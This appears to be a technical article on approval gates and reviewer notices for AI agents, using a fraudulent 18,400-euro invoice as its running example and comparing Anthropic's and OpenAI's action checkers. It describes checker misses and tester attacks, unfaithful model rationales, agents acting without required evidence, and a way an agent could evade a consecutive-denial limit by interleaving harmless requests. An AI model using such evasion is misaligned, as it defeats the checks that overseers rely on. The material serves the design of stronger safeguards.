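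Anthropic's current rules come close to this. To approve an action, the user must name it and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. A limit such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that a condition has been met. However, the checker finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it.

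According to Anthropic, a "hard deny" rule, such as the one against sending sensitive data outside, blocks an action even if an exception applies or the user consents. A "soft deny" rule no longer blocks the action if the user describes it directly and specifically.

It isn't clear how much the stricter rules help. In March, Anthropic reported that it had tried to fix the consent error by changing the prompt but had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In a later study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, but that figure doesn't separate errors about consent from errors about danger.

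Even a perfect judgement about consent wouldn't protect the company from the invoice fraud. Suppose the finance manager believes the email and tells the agent to pay the 18,400 euros to the new account. The manager has named the action, the amount and the destination, so there is strong support for the claim that the payment is authorised, but still none for the claim that the account belongs to the supplier. Victims of this fraud usually want to make the payment, so a payment gate has to check the two claims separately.

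### From a written explanation to a rule name

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. In most sessions, Anthropic now gives the name of the rule that the checker matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", instead of a written explanation.

A user can look up the full wording of the rule, which isn't possible with a reason the model wrote for one occasion. But the rule's name doesn't identify which part of the command matched or what consent was missing. For those details, the user has to open the list of recent denials and read the command. The user can also mark the action for retry there.

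The right remedy depends on why the block occurred. Anthropic recommends adding a destination to the list of trusted places if the agent will need it throughout the task, writing an allow rule for a command that never needs checking, and, for a one-off action, stating the intention in the next message. The software uses different wording when the checker fails to return a usable answer. The action still doesn't run, but the checker hasn't judged it unsafe, so this isn't a reason to change the rules.

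Auto mode involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. It then pauses and returns to ordinary approval prompts, so the next action that needs approval is held. If no user is present, the March version ended the run, but in the current version the action doesn't run and the agent continues working.

Anthropic relies on the agent to recover from most false holds. If the agent finds another route, a false hold adds only one extra attempt. This works less well for payments, because an agent that cannot pay one account should not look for another to pay.

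### How Codex explains and reconsiders a denial

OpenAI's Auto-review gives its checker more of the conversation. According to OpenAI, the checker receives the exact request and a compact record of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It has read-only access to look up missing context but rarely uses it.

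With this input, the checker could read the email about the supplier's account and mention it in the rationale. It would also see any text in the email or from the agent that is meant to make the payment look legitimate. Anthropic's comparison favours removing this material, but it covered only Anthropic's own checker and test set.

When Codex denies an action, it gives the agent a rationale. This may help the agent find a safer solution, but Trębacz and colleagues don't compare giving a rationale with a plain refusal. An agent that received only "denied" might also have tried something safer.

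Codex limits consecutive denials, but any other result resets the count. An agent could therefore avoid this limit by mixing harmless requests with ones that get denied, though the limit on denials within the last 50 reviews would still apply. OpenAI treats a timeout differently from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

The user can approve a denied action for a single retry by picking it from a list of up to ten recent denials. This is much stronger evidence that the user authorised the action than an instruction like "clean up the PR", because it shows exactly which action the user meant. The checker takes the approval into account but can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

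OpenAI's guide describes only the rationale in the checker's output. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent blog post, also lists a status, a risk level from low to critical, and a separate rating of the user's authorisation from unknown to high. If the post is accurate, an auditor could find every action that combined high risk with weak authorisation, the pattern behind most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

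Trębacz and colleagues give these results for the decisions themselves:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, compared with users' approvals | 99.1% approved |
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Artificial attacks through hidden instructions, three main categories | 99.3% denied |
| The same kind of attacks, all categories | 90.2% denied |

The remaining 0.9% in the first row aren't necessarily false holds, because users sometimes approve commands they don't understand. According to OpenAI, most of the additional misses in the last row were attacks that the checker rated as too minor to stop. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's checker missed 17%, but these figures don't show which checker is better, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. Testers have misled both companies' checkers into approving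 actions that should have been stopped.

### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

All of these figures measure decisions, but a checker can make the right decision and give a reason that had nothing to do with it. To test for this, a researcher changes one suspected cause, keeps everything else the same, and observes both the decision and the stated reason.

Let *x* be the original case and *x*′ the same case with the suspected cause *c* changed. A model can give different answers to the same input, so the researcher runs each version many times and compares how often the checker stops the action:

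$$\Delta_c = P(\text{stop} \mid x) - P(\text{stop} \mid x')$$

If the difference is clearly not zero, *c* influences the decision, and a faithful rationale should mention it. The possible results are:

| | The rationale mentions *c* | The rationale leaves out *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Changing *c* changes the decision | Evidence that the rationale is faithful | The rationale omits a real cause |
| Changing *c* doesn't change the decision | *c* may be irrelevant, or another reason may be enough on its own | No sign of a problem |

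For the invoice, the researcher could submit the same payment with and without a call-back record. Suppose the checker stops the payment only when the record is missing, but gives only the "unusually large amount" as its reason. That plausible reason would lead the reviewer to check the amount instead of phoning the supplier. The researcher should also read the rationale for the version with the record. If the reason given is still that nobody called, the model has made it up.

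Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the pattern. Later models had the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints to the answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

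Models that judge other models' work are closer to the models that check actions before they run. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them choose the better of two answers, with labels attached about who wrote each answer or when. The labels affected the choices, but the models almost never mentioned them in their written justifications and praised the content instead. This is direct evidence that a model can give a plausible reason for a verdict while leaving out what caused it. The study doesn't provide an error rate for auto mode or Auto-review, which use newer models and more detailed instructions.

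A rule name needs the same test, because in auto mode a model picks the name. A name like "[Data Exfiltration]" is easier to compare across versions of a case than a paragraph of prose, but it can still misstate the reason for the decision.

Faithfulness also matters for Anthropic's diagnosis of the actions its checker missed. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the checker detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. If it relied on the checker's written reasoning, the diagnosis depends on that reasoning being faithful. A direct test would replace "clean up the PR" with a message unrelated to the code changes. If the checker still approved the force-push, the original message didn't cause the mistake.

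A rationale can accurately describe the model's reasoning and still be wrong. For example, a model might approve a force-push by reasoning that "the user asked for a clean-up, so the force-push is authorised". A person who read this rationale could quickly spot the mistake, but in auto mode the action would already have run.

### How agents respond to missing evidence

The same method can show whether an agent's actions depend on the evidence it is supposed to check. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built 656 invented cases, such as refunding a duplicate charge, and tested five models, each in two versions of the surrounding software. In 86 of the cases, the model only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a fixed action, much as a checker does. The ten combinations of model and software were right in 78% to 98% of these cases.

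The agents did much worse when they had to gather the evidence themselves. In single-action tasks, they acted before they had all the required evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. Once they had the evidence, they nearly always carried out the action correctly.

Lin and colleagues then took 43 of the single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable. The three agents in this experiment acted less often than before, but still did so in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the missing record.

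In a further version, the person making the request stated that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. One might expect this to encourage the agents, but they acted less often. Giving them the relevant tool responses in a single package, with the record still missing, had a smaller effect:

| Agent | Record missing | Tool responses supplied together | Requester claims the record is fine |
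|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 of 43 | 13 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

The drop after the requester's claim was statistically clear for all three agents, but the drop for the package of responses was clear only for Qwen. The claim may have drawn the agents' attention to the missing record, or they may have noticed that the claim conflicted with what the tools returned. The experiment measured only what the agents did, so it cannot distinguish these explanations, and it didn't test whether any written reasons were faithful.

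The result also differs from the misses in auto mode, where the checker approved too much on weak evidence of consent. The two situations aren't the same, because Lin and colleagues studied agents carrying out tasks, and the requester's claim concerned a record rather than permission. A company therefore can't assume that its checker will become more cautious when someone writes "I already called the supplier".

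Lin and colleagues also explicitly warned the three agents that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe, but the warning had no clear effect on any of them. For the invoice, an instruction to "be careful about unconfirmed accounts" may therefore achieve little. A gate that looks up the call-back record can stop the payment even if the agent overlooks the missing evidence.

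## Risk scores compared with stated reasons

A risk score, whether a number or a level such as "high", doesn't include a reason that could be false. It can also reflect signals that would never count as a failed claim, such as the hour of the payment or the age of the account.

Risk scores make held actions easy to compare. A team with 480 held payments and time to review 50 can rank them more easily by score than by written reasons. The ranking should also take the amounts into account. A payment of 100 euros with an 82% chance of fraud has an expected loss of 82 euros, while one of 18,400 euros with a 10% chance has an expected loss of 1,840 euros.

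*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online retailer that works this way. A model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Fraud analysts review the orders in between, plus some others selected by the retailer's own rules. If the analysts have too much work, the retailer can move a threshold without rewriting any rules.

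### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm actually occurs. Among all actions with the score *s*, the share that turns out to be harmful should be *s*:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

If 1,000 payments each receive a score of 0.82, about 820 of them should be fraudulent. To test this, a company groups past payments by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its payments that were fraudulent. A sentence like "this looks suspicious" can't be tested this way.

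Many scores rank actions well without being calibrated. In the retailer's data, about 15% of the reviewed orders were fraudulent, although most had scores between 500 and 617 out of 1,000. An analyst who read a score of 550 as a 55% chance of fraud would therefore greatly overestimate the risk.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a model that gives every action a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose which actions to review.

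A gate also makes its score harder to check. If it blocks a payment, the company may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. To check the score, someone has to investigate a random sample of the blocked payments and another of those that went through.

### When a review is worth its cost

A calibrated score lets a company decide which actions to hold by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss if the harmful action goes through, and *c* the cost of a review, including the delay. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, the gate should hold an action instead of allowing it when

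$$p \times L > c$$

If reviewing the 18,400-euro invoice costs 15 euros, the gate should hold it when the chance of fraud is above 15 / 18,400, or about 0.08%. For a 40-euro payment with the same review cost, the chance would have to be above 37.5%. A single score threshold for all payments therefore holds too many small ones or too few large ones.

The gate can also refuse the payment without a review. With *D* as the cost of refusing an honest payment, which was 200 euros in the earlier calculation, refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *D*. The cheapest choice depends on the score:

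| Chance of fraud | Allow | Refuse | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | €9 | €200 | €15 | Allow |
| 82% | €15,088 | €36 | €15 | Review |
| 97% | €17,848 | €6 | €15 | Refuse |

On these numbers, a review is the cheapest choice when the probability of fraud is between about 0.08% and 92.5%. An invoice with a calibrated score of 0.82 falls within this range, so it is worth a phone call even though it is probably fraudulent.

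Reviewers make mistakes, which changes the thresholds. If they catch only half of the fraud, a review prevents half as much loss, and the lower threshold doubles to about 0.16%. A company that sets its thresholds without measuring its reviewers' accuracy is guessing at one of the main quantities they depend on.

### Why most actions marked "high risk" can be harmless

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. A gate misses 17% of the harmful actions and stops 0.4% of the harmless ones, which are the rates Anthropic reported for its two-pass checker. The results would be:

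| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 83 | about 400 | about 483 |
| Released | 17 | about 99,500 | about 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The share of stopped actions that are harmful is

$$\frac{83}{83 + 400} \approx 0.17$$

Only about one in six stopped actions is harmful, even though the gate stops just 0.4% of harmless actions. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so the gate stops more harmless actions than harmful ones even with a high detection rate.

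The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. With the same error rates:

| Harmful actions in 100,000 | Share of stopped actions that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 68% |

The uncertainty about the miss rate matters much less. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, about 19% of stopped actions are harmful at a miss rate of 9%, and about 15% at a miss rate of 30%. A company that adopts another company's checker should therefore estimate its own base rate before judging how likely a stopped action is to be harmful.

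Suppose the gate holds these 483 actions and labels them all "high risk". Only about one in six is harmful, but a reviewer might take the label to mean that each one probably is. Even so, a held action is about 170 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. If the action is the 18,400-euro invoice, a 17% chance of fraud is far above the 1.1% at which refusing becomes cheaper than approving, so the reviewer shouldn't approve it just because most held actions are harmless. A label such as "about one in six of these is harmful" would convey the risk better than "high risk", if the company has the data to support it.

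The same arithmetic shows what a stricter threshold costs. Anthropic's first pass alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. In this example, the first pass would catch about 10 more harmful actions than both passes together but stop about 8,100 more harmless ones. If people reviewed every stop, that would mean roughly 780 extra reviews for each extra harmful action caught. At 2 euros per review, the stricter setting pays for itself only if the extra harmful actions it catches would cause more than about 1,560 euros of damage on average.

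### What 0.82 leaves out

A reviewer who sees "risk 0.82" on an invoice knows how urgent it is but not what to do. The score could be high because the bank account is new, because the amount is unusual for this supplier, or because the request came late on a Friday. The reviewer would call the supplier about a new account but ask the purchasing department about an unusual amount. Without a stated reason, the reviewer has to search the whole file.

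The score also doesn't show what evidence would establish whether the payment is legitimate. If the reviewer calls the supplier and confirms the account, the payment should become much less suspicious. But if the model has no input for call-backs, the score will still be 0.82 after the call. The reviewer then has to decide whether to disregard the score without knowing whether the account was the reason it was high.

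The message "no call-back record" avoids both problems, but it doesn't prove fraud. Most suppliers who change banks are presumably honest, so most payments held for this reason would be harmless too. Naming the claim helps because the reviewer can then find out which ones are harmless.

### Confidence scores and explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether scores or explanations help people decide when to rely on a model. They asked 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to guess whether people in US census data earned more than 50,000 dollars. Each worker made 40 predictions and could then replace each one with the model's. Half of the workers saw a confidence score, which showed how often out of ten the model was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues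 had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

The workers who saw the scores relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see the scores relied on it about equally regardless of its confidence. But the scores didn't make the workers' final answers more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%. The cases in which the model was unsure were also hard for the workers, so knowing when to doubt the model didn't help them find a better answer.

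In a second experiment, nine other workers saw a chart instead of a confidence score. The chart showed how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had raised or lowered the prediction. It had no clear effect on the workers' accuracy or on when they relied on the model. But the comparison involved only 27 people (these nine, nine who saw confidence scores, and nine who saw neither), so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

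Confidence is also different from risk. When there are only two possible outcomes, a model that estimates a 5% chance of fraud is as confident as one that estimates 95%. If a screen shows "95%" without a label, the payment could be very safe or very risky.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may improve decisions when people know things the model doesn't. The invoice reviewer can learn such things by phoning the supplier, but the census workers had no way to learn them.

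### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Two more studies tested professionals on their usual work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review real orders from an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data with a fraud score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced these lists.

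Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts but made it more realistic. Jesus and colleagues had selected the orders so that half were fraudulent, while the new study kept the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, and the study used 500 orders for each type of display instead of 200 or 300. Two extra displays listed random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

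| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and a real explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s |
| Data, score and random or irrelevant features | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2–82.7% | 56.3–62.2 s |

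The score made the analysts faster in both studies, but less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second. Adding an explanation to the score produced no statistically clear gain in accuracy in either study. In the second, the analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations.

The times in the second study include ten minutes that the researchers added for each escalated order to represent the senior analyst's work. With the score, escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The score therefore saved time mainly because analysts asked for help less often, which is a real saving only if their own decisions were good enough.

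Accuracy is also a poor measure here. When 15% of orders are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is better than any result in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{3 \times (\text{value of approved fraud}) + 0.8 \times (\text{value of rejected honest orders})}{4 \times (\text{value of all honest orders})}$$

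The weights are estimates that include later effects. For example, an honest customer is worth four times the current order, because the researchers expected future purchases worth three times that order. Approving everything would lose about 13% by this measure if fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value. The analysts lost 9.5% with the data alone, 8.9% with the score, and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations. None of the explanations differed clearly from the score alone, and the score didn't differ clearly from the data alone.

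The score didn't reduce this loss much because it mainly helped analysts approve more honest orders, and missing fraud costs more than rejecting an honest order. Analysts caught about half of the fraud with or without the score, and about 40% with the explanations. That drop wasn't statistically clear, but each display included only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the study was too small to rule out that the explanations made analysts miss more fraud.

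With these weights, the retailer's analyst should reject an order if the chance of fraud is above 0.8 / (3 + 0.8), or about 21%, compared with 1.1% for the invoice. A score of 0.10 should therefore lead to approval for the order, but a phone call or a refusal for the invoice.

It isn't clear why the score lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to the artificial share of fraud, which may have conflicted with what the analysts expected. But the different mix of orders doesn't explain the reversal by itself, because applying the first study's error rates to orders with 15% fraud still gives an accuracy of about 77% without the score and 72% with it. Either the analysts responded differently to the score, or the smaller first study may have produced a chance result.

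Participants in both studies saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice could have influenced the results. In the second study, SHAP was the first explanation shown, and the random and irrelevant lists were the last. The researchers suggest that by the time the analysts saw those lists, they had become better at ignoring explanations. It's also uncertain how far results from only three analysts apply to other people.

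### Why a list of features may not help

The explanations in these studies described the risk score rather than the case itself. An analyst who sees a red line for "time since last transaction" learns that this feature raised the score, but not why it matters or what to check. By contrast, an analyst who reads "no call-back record" learns which record the company requires but doesn't have. The poor results for feature lists therefore don't show that naming a failing claim would also be useless.

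The lists had other weaknesses. In the first study, the most common feature in LIME's lists appeared in 89.7% of them, so it did little to help an analyst tell one order from another. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only about half of their features, even though they were explaining the same scores. An analyst could have received quite different reasons for the same order depending on which method the company had installed.

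In interviews after the second study, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against other data or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier orders. One analyst stopped using the explanations when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. Another double-checked them, which took time.

These requests are a reason to name the claim and the missing record, but analysts don't always judge well what helps them. They were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, though their decisions were no better. They recognised the random and irrelevant lists as poor information, yet performed about as well with them.

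### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A bare score can be less harmful than it seems if its users also have good evidence of their own. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, without any explanation.

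A software fault then made some of the scores wrong, often because the system filled in zeros for information that existed. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool.

The staff did not always follow the wrong scores. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate cases marked as the most serious. They investigated 66% of all cases with this marking, but 57% of those marked by mistake.

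Agreement with the recalculated score doesn't prove that staff decided well, because that score can also be wrong about a child's situation. Home visits provide some independent evidence that they did. Among visited families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

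The researchers think it mattered that the staff could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which didn't contain the false zeros. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. An explanation might have exposed the fault by showing the wrong inputs, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the records because the summary looked complete. The study didn't test either possibility, because nobody received an explanation.

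For the invoice, this suggests giving the reviewer access to the call log and the original emails, whatever else is on the screen. The reviewer needs evidence independent of the supplier file, which may already contain the criminal's bank account.

These studies date from 2020 to 2022, and none involved actions by AI agents. They don't compare a score with a message that names the failing claim, so they don't show which of the two invoice messages would lead to better decisions.

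### When a score isn't a sufficient reason

Under US credit law, a lender that refuses a credit application can't give the applicant a bare score as the reason. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the lender acted on its internal standards or policies.

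The lender may still use a score to decide. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons it gives must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used, and it can't leave out a principal one. This is close to the requirement for a faithful explanation. For example, a lender can't refuse someone because of their debts and cite their short employment history instead.

The rule doesn't cover a company's reviewers or a payment held for suspected fraud, but it is a useful comparison for anyone designing a notice, because statements such as "risk score too high" and "blocked by company policy" would not satisfy it. However, it has a different purpose from a reviewer's screen. A principal reason such as "income too low" explains the refusal but may not tell the applicant which document would change it.

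### Showing both

A system can give the reviewer a score and a reason together. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a gate for AI agents that produces a report before each action. The report contains a decision, a risk level from "none" to "critical", a confidence number, the rules that matched and the evidence for them. It can also include a safer action. For example, if an agent tries to let every user of a computer change a folder, the safer action could be a setting that lets only the owner change it.

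The confidence number looks like a probability, but it comes from a short list of fixed values:

| What the gate found | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A dangerous sequence of actions | 0.97 |
| A risky pattern and a broken rule | 0.95 |
| Only one of the two | 0.80 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.60 |
| The gate itself failed | 0.30 |

Yang chose the confidence values so that stronger evidence gives a higher number, which makes them suitable for ranking evidence but not necessarily calibrated. On a test set of 300 actions, more than 90% of the gate's decisions to allow an action were correct, so 0.60 probably greatly understates the chance that such a decision is right. A reviewer would learn more from the stated reason "no rule matched" than from "confidence 0.60".

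The risk level is also less reliable than the decision. On the same test set, the gate made the expected decision 95.0% of the time but gave the expected risk level only 73.7%. About half of the wrong levels confused "high" with "critical", a distinction that Yang considers subjective even for people. Yang wrote the labels for the test set, and no human reviewers took part in the study.

The share of flagged actions that are harmful also depends on the base rate. The gate should have blocked 43% of the actions in the test set. It flagged 2.3% of the harmless actions and failed to stop 5.4% of the harmful ones. If those error rates held when only 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, about one flagged action in 25 would be harmful. Adding a language model as a second judge reduced the share of harmful actions missed to 0.8% but raised the share of harmless actions flagged to 9.0%. At those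 rates, about one flagged action in 90 would be harmful.

In a combined design, the score is most useful before a reviewer opens the case, because it helps decide which payments to hold and which to review first. Once the case is open, the failing claim is more useful, because it tells the reviewer what to check. The two can also disagree:

| | A claim fails | No claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Check the claim first, then look for other problems | Look for a danger the rules don't cover |
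| Low score | Check the claim anyway | Allow the payment, or treat it as a routine hold |

Suppose the reviewer finds that a colleague did call the supplier but forgot to file the record. The ownership claim now has support. If the score was high only because of the new account, the reviewer can approve the payment. If the gate includes the call and the recalculated score is still 0.82, the reviewer should find out what else is unusual about the payment before releasing the money.

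## Writing the notice and arranging the reviewer's screen

After the gate holds a payment, it has reason codes, check results and perhaps a score. Someone has to decide which of these the reviewer sees first, which stay behind a link, and what the buttons do. Browser makers have long worked on a similar problem, because a browser also interrupts people partway through a task and requires them to choose whether to continue.

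### Understanding a warning and heeding it

A browser shows a warning when it can't confirm that it has reached the real website, or when the encryption is too weak. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned this warning for Google Chrome (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They wanted users to understand the danger (comprehension) or, failing that, to turn back (adherence).

The new text avoided technical terms and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to about seventh. Felt and colleagues compared it with the warnings of four browsers in short surveys with 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 49.2% with the new text. The question had only two answers, so people who read the new text did no better than guessing.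 The new text also didn't help them identify which data were at risk.

In a field experiment, users of Chrome's test releases then saw one of four versions:

| Text | Design | Warnings after which users turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". These design changes strongly affected what users did, while the new wording alone had almost no effect. After Google released the grey version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

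A large "Refuse" button on a payment gate would follow the same design, but it could also stop more honest payments. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they don't know how many of the extra users who turned back avoided any danger. Suppose that 17% of held payments are fraudulent, as in the earlier example, and that a larger button leads to 100 extra refusals regardless of whether the payments are honest. These refusals stop 17 fraudulent payments and 83 honest ones. If each honest refusal costs 200 euros, the button saves money only when the average fraudulent payment exceeds about 980 euros. For the invoice, the company would do better to emphasise the phone call, which costs little whether the payment is honest or fraudulent.

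Understanding warnings helps people respond to each one according to its risk. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) describes a 2008 survey of 400 browser users, most of whom didn't understand the warnings. Those who did were more likely to heed a warning that the website's name didn't match its certificate, but they considered an expired certificate a low risk. Reviewers should likewise worry more when a bank names a different account holder than when a record is a week out of date. The paper also reports that people have become more likely to heed browser warnings over the years, although their understanding has stayed low.

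### What people look at in a request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people who work in software decide on requests from coding agents. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% reported skimming them, and 20.6% reported approving them by default. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the file named in the request (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

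Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve requests that only read data, and most (81.3%) were more willing to approve requests with clear limits. Most also checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%), or when they hadn't expected the request (63.6%). About two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

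Respondents may have overrated themselves. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the people interviewed described only partial understanding or none. The participants were also volunteers who work in software, so accounts clerks may behave differently.

Checking whether a request fits the task is sensible for a coding agent, but it wouldn't catch the invoice fraud. The invoice agent's task is to pay invoices, and the held action pays one the company really owes. A reviewer who relies on this check would probably approve the payment, so the notice has to show that the account is unconfirmed.

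### The order of the notice

The notice should start with the exact action and its consequence, since many people read little else. The software should take the amount and the account from the saved request, not from the agent's summary, because the system will run the saved request. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether anyone can undo the action, and how. Deleting a file that has a backup is a small risk, but a company may never recover money it has sent to a criminal.

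The failing claim comes next, in words the reviewer uses at work. If the company uses Zhu and Wang's gate and approves supplier accounts only after a call, the reason code for the invoice would be "authoritative_intent_destination_unavailable", which means the gate found no approved destination to compare with the payment. A clerk needs a sentence such as "Nobody has confirmed that this account belongs to the supplier". The company can write a sentence for each code in advance, with different wording for unsupported and contradicted claims.

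Felt and colleagues found it hard to write a browser warning that was short and simple but also specific. They kept it brief because people often skip long text entirely, and simple because browsers have a broad audience. A company knows who its reviewers are and can train them, so it can use a term like "call-back" and leave room for details.

A routine hold, where no claim has failed, should look different from a warning. The notice could read "All checks passed. Payments above 10,000 euros need your approval." *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) warns that people who get used to ignoring warnings in one setting may do the same in similar ones. If every hold looks like a warning, reviewers may start to treat failing claims as routine too.

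Below the claim, the notice should list the support the gate looked for and didn't find, with the place and time of the search. "No call-back for this account in the call log, checked today at 09:12" is better than "account unverified". A reviewer who knows that a colleague phoned the supplier yesterday can then see that the record is missing and ask the colleague to file it.

The reviewer also needs to know what would settle the claim. Xu et al. (2017) found that system administrators dealing with denied access often grant too much of it. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error, which Xu et al. blame partly on poor feedback. A clerk who sees only "account not approved" could make a similar mistake by adding the account to the approved list. The payment would then go through without anyone having confirmed the account.

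For the invoice, the notice should give the supplier's phone number and the date someone added it to the supplier file. A number that arrived with the email two days ago is useless, even if someone has since copied it into the file.

Each piece of evidence needs a link to its source. Access to the original records seems to have helped the child-welfare staff notice wrong scores, and the reviewer may see something in the email that the gate missed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends saving the full context before notifying the reviewer, and showing it in the same secure system where the reviewer approves or refuses the action. AWS suggests links that expire quickly for approvals by email, but email is a poor channel for approving payments because a criminal can also send a convincing approval request.

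### Separating facts from statements

Zhu and Wang list seven kinds of evidence that a future review screen should show. For the held invoice, they could look like this:

| Evidence | On the screen |
|---|---|
| The tool, operation, target, limits and destination | Payment of €18,400 to the account ending 4471 |
| The purpose of the user's request | Pay this week's invoices |
| The policy and routing decisions | Payment rule 12: confirm new accounts |
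| Risk, uncertainty and untrusted material | High-risk tool; the agent reports low uncertainty; an outside email is involved |
| The results of the checks | Amount matches; account unknown |
| Whether evidence is current, stale, missing or redacted | Purchase order current; call-back for the old account stale; call-back for the new account missing |
| The reviewer's choices and their effects | The buttons, with a line about each |

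Rule numbers and risk categories help an auditor more than a clerk, so they can go behind a "Details" link. The other entries belong on the main screen.

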